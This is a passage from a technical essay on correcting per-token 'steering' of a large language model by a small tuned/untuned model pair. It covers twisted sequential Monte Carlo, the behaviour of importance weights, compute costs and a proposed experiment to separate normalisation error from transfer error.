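Zhao and colleagues address the cause of the uneven weights with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a function to estimate the look-ahead factor F for any partial response. The sampler then draws each token in proportion to B · w · F instead of B · w, and importance weights correct for errors in the estimate. If the estimate were perfect, all the weights would be equal and one particle would be enough. In the two-token example, the sampler would then draw *a* as the first token 82% of the time, and all eight samples would count fully.

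Each training update raises the estimate on partial texts from responses weighted to match the target, and lowers it on partial texts from the model as guided by the current estimate. A poor estimate makes the sampler less efficient, but the output still approaches the target as the number of particles grows, because the final weights use the true score of each complete response.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on small models. For one-star product reviews written by GPT-2 Medium, the divergence between the learned sampler and the target was about 0.5 nats in both directions, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 for ordinary reinforcement learning towards the same target. The divergence was much larger for harder targets. When the model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given ending, it was 24 nats in one direction and 9 in the other.

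For steering, log F is the difference between the large and the small base model's forecasts of future reward. The function would have to learn only this difference, which may be easier than learning the whole forecast. But F is an expectation over the large model's continuations, so training needs many of them, and each new combination of models needs its own function. Part of the appeal of steering is that it requires no training for the large model, and learning F gives that up. For power sampling, Ji and colleagues instead simulate a few continuations of the leading candidates at each step. Azizi and colleagues put the running time of this method at 2.5 to 3.5 times that of ordinary sampling.

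A cheaper rule that looks at only one token can't replace this information in general. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for power sampling in two ways:

- **Odds between two tokens.** The odds under the whole-response target differ from those under low-temperature sampling by a factor that depends on how widely the continuations of each token are spread. A rule that sees only the next-token probabilities doesn't know this spread.
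- **Variance of the weights.** When the weights measure the distance to the true target for partial texts, only one way of drawing the next token minimises their variance. It is to use the target's own next-token probabilities, which require a sum over all continuations.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Azizi and colleagues, who compare only rules that ignore future tokens. For steering, the odds differ by the corresponding factor F(a)/F(b), which is 4.6 in the two-token example. But the theorem shows only that a one-step rule can't match the target in every case. A tuned-to-untuned ratio contains the small model's forecast, so S may be much closer to G than low-temperature sampling is to its own target.

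### Why steering weights can explode

The weights are better behaved in most of the published tests than they would be in steering. When Kurennoy and colleagues combine models, the powers are positive and add up to 1, so no local normaliser or weight can exceed 1. This bound allows exact sampling by drawing a response, keeping it with probability equal to its weight, and starting again if it is rejected.

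Steering divides by the small untuned model's probability, which can be close to zero. If U gives a token a probability of 0.0001, T gives it 0.1 and B gives it 0.3, that token alone adds 300 to the local normaliser. If seven responses have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 300, the effective sample size is 1.05. Metropolis–Hastings would switch to the eighth response and almost never leave it. A strength above 1 makes such cases worse.

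Capping the ratio for each token limits the effect of extreme values. The sampler and the weights must then use the same cap, and the capped ratios define a slightly different target from G. Mitchell and colleagues found little change in helpfulness when they ignored the ratio between the base models at unlikely tokens, so a cap may also have little effect on helpfulness, but nobody knows how much it would stabilise the weights.

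### What correction costs

Recording the weights takes almost no extra computation, whereas each extra response needs its own run of all three models. Graphics processors can generate several responses in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the computation. In Kurennoy and colleagues' tests on one processor, generating three responses at once tripled the number of tokens but lengthened the wait by only 16% to 20%. On MATH500, Azizi and colleagues' corrected sampler took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the method that repeatedly rewrites a response.

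Chan and colleagues' software was slower. With Llama 3.1 8B and two prompts, the time for each structured-data task was:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no combination | 0.33 |
| Per-token product of two prompts | 1.93 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 |

Combining models with different vocabularies one byte at a time took 76 to 155 seconds with 10 particles. Such delays matter in a product that answers users, but they are acceptable in a one-off measurement on a few hundred prompts.

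### The nearest published test

No published study seems to have made this measurement for a small pair's ratio applied to a larger base model. The closest is by Hamidieh and colleagues, who tuned copies of one base model with reinforcement learning, each for a different reward, and combined the copies token by token to predict the result of training on a new reward. They also trained a model directly on that reward, which let them compare the per-token sampler with the model it was meant to imitate.

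On mathematics problems, Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model trained for correct answers with one trained for response length. The combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly tuned model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. So the two errors were either small in this test or largely cancelled each other. The comparison doesn't separate them, and the researchers list the per-token approximation among the assumptions whose effect on their predictions is unknown. The combined models also shared one base model, so the results don't show how the errors compare when a small pair steers a large model.

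Their other results show that scores alone can mislead, because two models can earn the same reward by writing quite different text. With models tuned offline on fixed pairs of responses, the combination earned roughly the same reward as the directly tuned model. But its predictions were closer than the untuned model's to those of the directly tuned model in only 13 of 32 cases.

### An experiment that would separate the two errors

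The experiment needs one model family with small and large base models, and both should be tuned on the same data with the same method. Otherwise a difference in training would count as transfer error. It could use the prompts on which Mitchell and colleagues measured helpfulness and factuality, and proceed as follows:

1. Give every model the same prompt, including any system message, and sample at temperature 1 with the strength fixed at 1. A different strength would change both S and G.
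2. Draw 64 responses per prompt from S and record their log-weights.
3. Draw the same number from the directly tuned model, and from a second copy tuned with a different random seed. Hamidieh and colleagues used such a copy to see how much training varies by itself.
4. Have one judge score all the responses without knowing their source, with helpfulness and factuality scored separately.
5. Compute the plain average for S and the weighted average for G, using 4, 16 and 64 responses. Report the effective sample size for each prompt.
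6. Repeat the correction with sequential Monte Carlo where the effective sample size is low.

Replacing the small pair's ratio with the large pair's own ratio checks the software, because S then becomes the directly tuned model and every log Z_t must be zero.

Let D, G and S be the three average scores. The total gap, D − S, is the sum of G − S, caused by normalising at each token, and D − G, caused by the borrowed ratio. With an effective sample size of 10 on each of 256 prompts, random variation in a pass-or-fail score would add a standard error of at most about one point to the estimate of G, so a normalisation error of a few points would be detectable.

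| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| G scores about the same as S, and both score below D | The small models' ratio explains the gap |
| G scores about the same as D, and S scores lower | Normalising at each token explains the gap |
| G scores between S and D | Both errors contribute, in proportion to the two distances |
| G scores further from D than S does | The errors partly cancel, and better sampling would widen the gap |
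| Most prompts have a very low effective sample size | The experiment doesn't show where G lies |

If G and S score the same, the weights show why. Nearly equal weights suggest that the two distributions hardly differ, while widely varying weights mean that they differ in ways the score doesn't measure. This could happen with code, for example, because two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names or helper functions, as Arzhantsev and colleagues note. An incomplete correction leaves the estimate for G too close to S, so it would understate the normalisation error. Repeating step 5 with different numbers of responses checks for this. If the weighted score still changes between 16 and 64 responses, it hasn't reached G's score.

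The results should also be broken down by length, because the normalisation error can build up over a response. If G − S grows from one-sentence answers to page-long ones while D − G stays about the same, normalising at each token matters mainly for long text. If the total gap is already as large for one-sentence answers, the ratio is the more likely cause. The comparison should group prompts by the length of answer they call for rather than by the length of the responses, because correction can change response length. On GSM8K, Kurennoy and colleagues' corrected solutions were 11 to 42 tokens shorter on average. Grouping by response length would then compare answers to different questions.
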